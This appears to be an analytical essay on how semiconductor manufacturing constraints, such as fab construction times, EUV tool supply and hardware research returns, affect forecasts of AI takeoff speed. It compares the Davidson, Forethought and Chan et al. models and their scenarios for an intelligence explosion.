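With a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude, takeoff lasts 2.7 years. It would last 3.2 years if computing stopped getting cheaper, 2.8 years at the cautious pace of 30% a year, and 1.4 years at the optimistic pace of 309%. But 1.4 years is too short, because the optimistic pace assumes that AI already does all the cognitive work, which happens only at the end of takeoff. By comparison, the presentation's range for the gap, one to eight orders of magnitude, gives a takeoff of nine months to six years at the same speed as in the 2.7-year case.

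Manufacturing also affects the spending row, because money buys more computing only if the chips have been made. At first, an AI company can work around this by using a larger share of existing chips in its biggest training run. According to Open Philanthropy, that share could triple each year until it reached a limit. Without any help from AI in research, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share was rising and 0.4 afterwards. Crossing a narrow gap might therefore require few new chips, while crossing a wide one would continue well into the later period, when fab output limits growth.

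The simulations show hardware progress speeding up late. The table gives median doubling times in years.

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A doubling time of 0.3 years is about 16 weeks, roughly the time an advanced wafer spends in the fab. With *r* at 5.2 and cumulative research at its usual starting level, reaching that pace would require annual research to rise about eightfold. If *r* were only 1.7 for all hardware research, annual research would have to rise 25-fold, more than twice the ceiling in the optimistic case. The final surge in hardware is therefore very sensitive to the manufacturing assumptions, but the surge comes too late to change the length of takeoff much.

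Davidson's forecast for the period after AI matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks also depends mainly on software. He expects AI to far surpass those professionals in less than a year, mostly because the first systems to match them would multiply software research more than tenfold. Open Philanthropy lists physical experiments as something that could slow hardware progress in that year, and the presentation adds the time needed to build fabs. Neither would prevent improvements to software that runs on existing chips.

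### A singularity within six years

The innovation-network simulation by Davidson and colleagues appears to depend even less on chipmakers. They calibrated it to trends in AI progress, then simulated automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth reached a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations gave infinite output. No real economy could produce that, so the result is best read as a forecast of extremely fast growth until something outside the model stops it.

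AI does very little hardware research in this scenario. In the simple version of the Full Takeoff Model's equations, automating 5% of cognitive tasks adds 3.5 percentage points to the yearly growth of hardware research if AI's computing power doubles roughly every eight months. That would eventually add 18 points to the growth of FLOP per dollar with *r* at 5.2, or 6 points with *r* at 1.7. The two models differ, so these figures only indicate scale, but automated chip research does not appear to cause the singularity.

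The result may depend more on chipmaking because higher output pays for more research, and some of that research needs equipment and computing power. Six years is long enough for three rounds of upgrades to existing fabs but only one round of new leading-edge fabs. If the acceleration needed several generations of fabs, each paid for by the growth that the previous one made possible, it could not happen in six years unless fabs were built much faster.

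Chip research can also make up for a weak return in software. Forethought cites an estimate that each doubling of cognitive input to software research doubles output 1.2 times, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, software alone passes the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress. At 0.4, other loops would have to supply at least 0.6. Even the cautious estimate for process research, about 1.0 after allowing for the cognitive share, would supply that for as long as equipment didn't run short. A low return in manufacturing would therefore mainly delay acceleration rather than rule it out.

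### Forecasts that take computing as given

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, holds the supply of computing fixed in its baseline model and asks whether AI can improve algorithms fast enough to sustain an acceleration. It concludes that this would require research effort to rise by at least 15% for each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the recent figure at 9% and rising. The 15% threshold doesn't depend on how fast anyone can build a fab. The paper leaves models with several research sectors, including hardware, to future work.

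Computing still affects the estimate indirectly. The calibration assumes that computing for experiments roughly tripled each year and that the number of researchers grew at a similar rate. Past software progress therefore happened while the chip supply was growing rapidly, so it is weak evidence of what the same researchers could have done with a fixed number of chips.

In a later version of the model, economic growth pays for more computing. The model assumes that a 1% rise in output brings a 1% rise in the computing added each year, so the chip industry always expands in line with its customers' budgets. If a shortage of EUV tools meant that 1% more output brought only 0.5% more computing, all the feedback through computing would be half as strong. The one-for-one relationship is probably the paper's most important assumption about manufacturing, and it is easy to miss because it isn't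 stated in terms of fabs or tools.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set hardware aside and ask how far software could go alone. They do this because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, while hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction. They cite estimates that put software's return between 1.2 and 1.9. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, its pace would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation, which is less time than a major fab upgrade takes.

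Forecasts of a software-driven explosion are weakest in their assumptions about how much computing experiments need. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available rule out such an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. If small experiments can show what will work at large scale, the forecasts barely depend on manufacturing. Otherwise, software progress would depend on the supply of chips, and researchers would have to wait for fabs to expand before finding better algorithms.

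### Three scenarios for an intelligence explosion

Forethought describes three scenarios that it considers fairly plausible.

| Scenario | Software | Hardware | What the fabs' delays affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Progress does not accelerate, even with help from better chips | Chip production joins the loop; growth starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and becomes extremely fast later | The pace from the beginning |
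| Bumpy | A rapid explosion slows after a roughly 1,000-fold gain in effective compute | Chip technology, and perhaps production, starts somewhat slowly, then accelerates | The length of the lull |
| Rapid | An explosion lasting months brings a gain of a million-fold or more | Better technology has already cut the delays, so hardware accelerates before software slows | Little, if AI can shorten them in time |

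The right-hand column follows from the structure of each scenario. In the gradual scenario, a two-year error in the time to build a fab changes the forecast almost from the start. In the bumpy scenario, the same error changes how long the world has to adjust to the first jump. If the computing power of AI chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, chipmakers would take about seven and a half years to match a 1,000-fold gain from software.

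Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration, and a 90% chance that all three feedback loops together could. The difference implies roughly a 40% chance that an acceleration is possible but requires the semiconductor industry.

Manufacturing assumptions matter more for forecasts of the final level of AI capabilities than for forecasts of the next two years. Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and that improvements in chip technology and Earth-based chip production could add another 11. Hardware therefore accounts for nearly half of the possible growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

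### Whether better software would shorten the delays

The rapid scenario depends on Forethought's argument that quick improvements come first and produce AI that can shorten the longer delays. Companies would begin by changing existing AI models, then move to chip designs that existing fabs can make without new equipment. By the time further progress required new fabs, AI might have shortened the four years it takes to build one.

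AI could plausibly shorten these delays because so much labour would be available. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matched top human researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Some could redesign a machine to need fewer rare parts, while others worked for the suppliers of the remaining parts. Today's schedules also reflect what customers will pay and how much risk suppliers will accept, so physical limits don't account for all of the delay.

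The strength of the argument depends on how much AI can speed up the remaining physical work. Suppose the software explosion lasts six months, and work on a fab starts at the usual pace on the first day of the explosion. After six months, AI speeds up all the remaining work.

| Speed of the remaining work | Two-year fab upgrade | New fab taking 4.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 years | 4.5 years |
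| Twice as fast | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| Ten times as fast | 8 months | 11 months |

A tenfold speed-up would nearly eliminate the lull in the bumpy scenario. A twofold speed-up would leave a lull of nine months for an upgrade or two years for a new fab, during which nearly all further progress would have to come from software.

The usual reply is that greater intelligence doesn't remove the physical steps. Chan, Davidson and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientists would still need time for experiments, and companies would still have to create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. A tenfold speed-up is especially hard to believe for a fab, where the last months are spent installing tools and running wafers to raise the yield. To finish the remaining work in five months, the fab would have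 to do both in little more time than one full wafer run takes today.

A new fab cannot open until its slowest critical supplier delivers. To shorten that wait, AI would have to help nearly every critical supplier, including the maker of ASML's mirrors, at about the same time. The argument that AI could shorten delays is therefore more convincing for fab upgrades, where much of the equipment is already familiar, than for a new generation of tools.

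A twofold or threefold reduction in manufacturing time over several years seems much easier to defend than a tenfold reduction within months. The argument that slow manufacturing steps limit progress is weaker over longer periods, since a superhuman AI might find a way of making chips that avoids those steps. Nobody can usefully predict when that might happen, and any new method would need experiments and factories.

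### Observations that would favour each side

Forethought's argument would be better supported if manufacturing schedules became much shorter soon after a large advance in AI software. For example, a chipmaker might complete a major upgrade in one year instead of two, or bring a new process to high yield after far fewer full runs. The evidence would be stronger if several suppliers delivered faster at once, because a single company can shorten its schedule by paying for priority.

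The reply would gain support if AI took over nearly all AI research while fabs and toolmakers kept to their old schedules. Something like the start of this pattern is already visible. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. In October, ASML still expected demand for its EUV tools to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. But this is weak evidence so far, because the software explosion that is supposed to shorten the delays has not happened.

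Both sides expect AI to speed up chip design, so rapid gains in chips made on existing processes would not favour either. The time between process nodes would be more informative. If AI doubled the pace of design within a few years and new nodes still arrived every three years, the pace of manufacturing would not depend on the pace of design. If nodes began to arrive every 18 months, without lower yields or smaller density gains, manufacturing delays would be shrinking as the rapid scenario requires.
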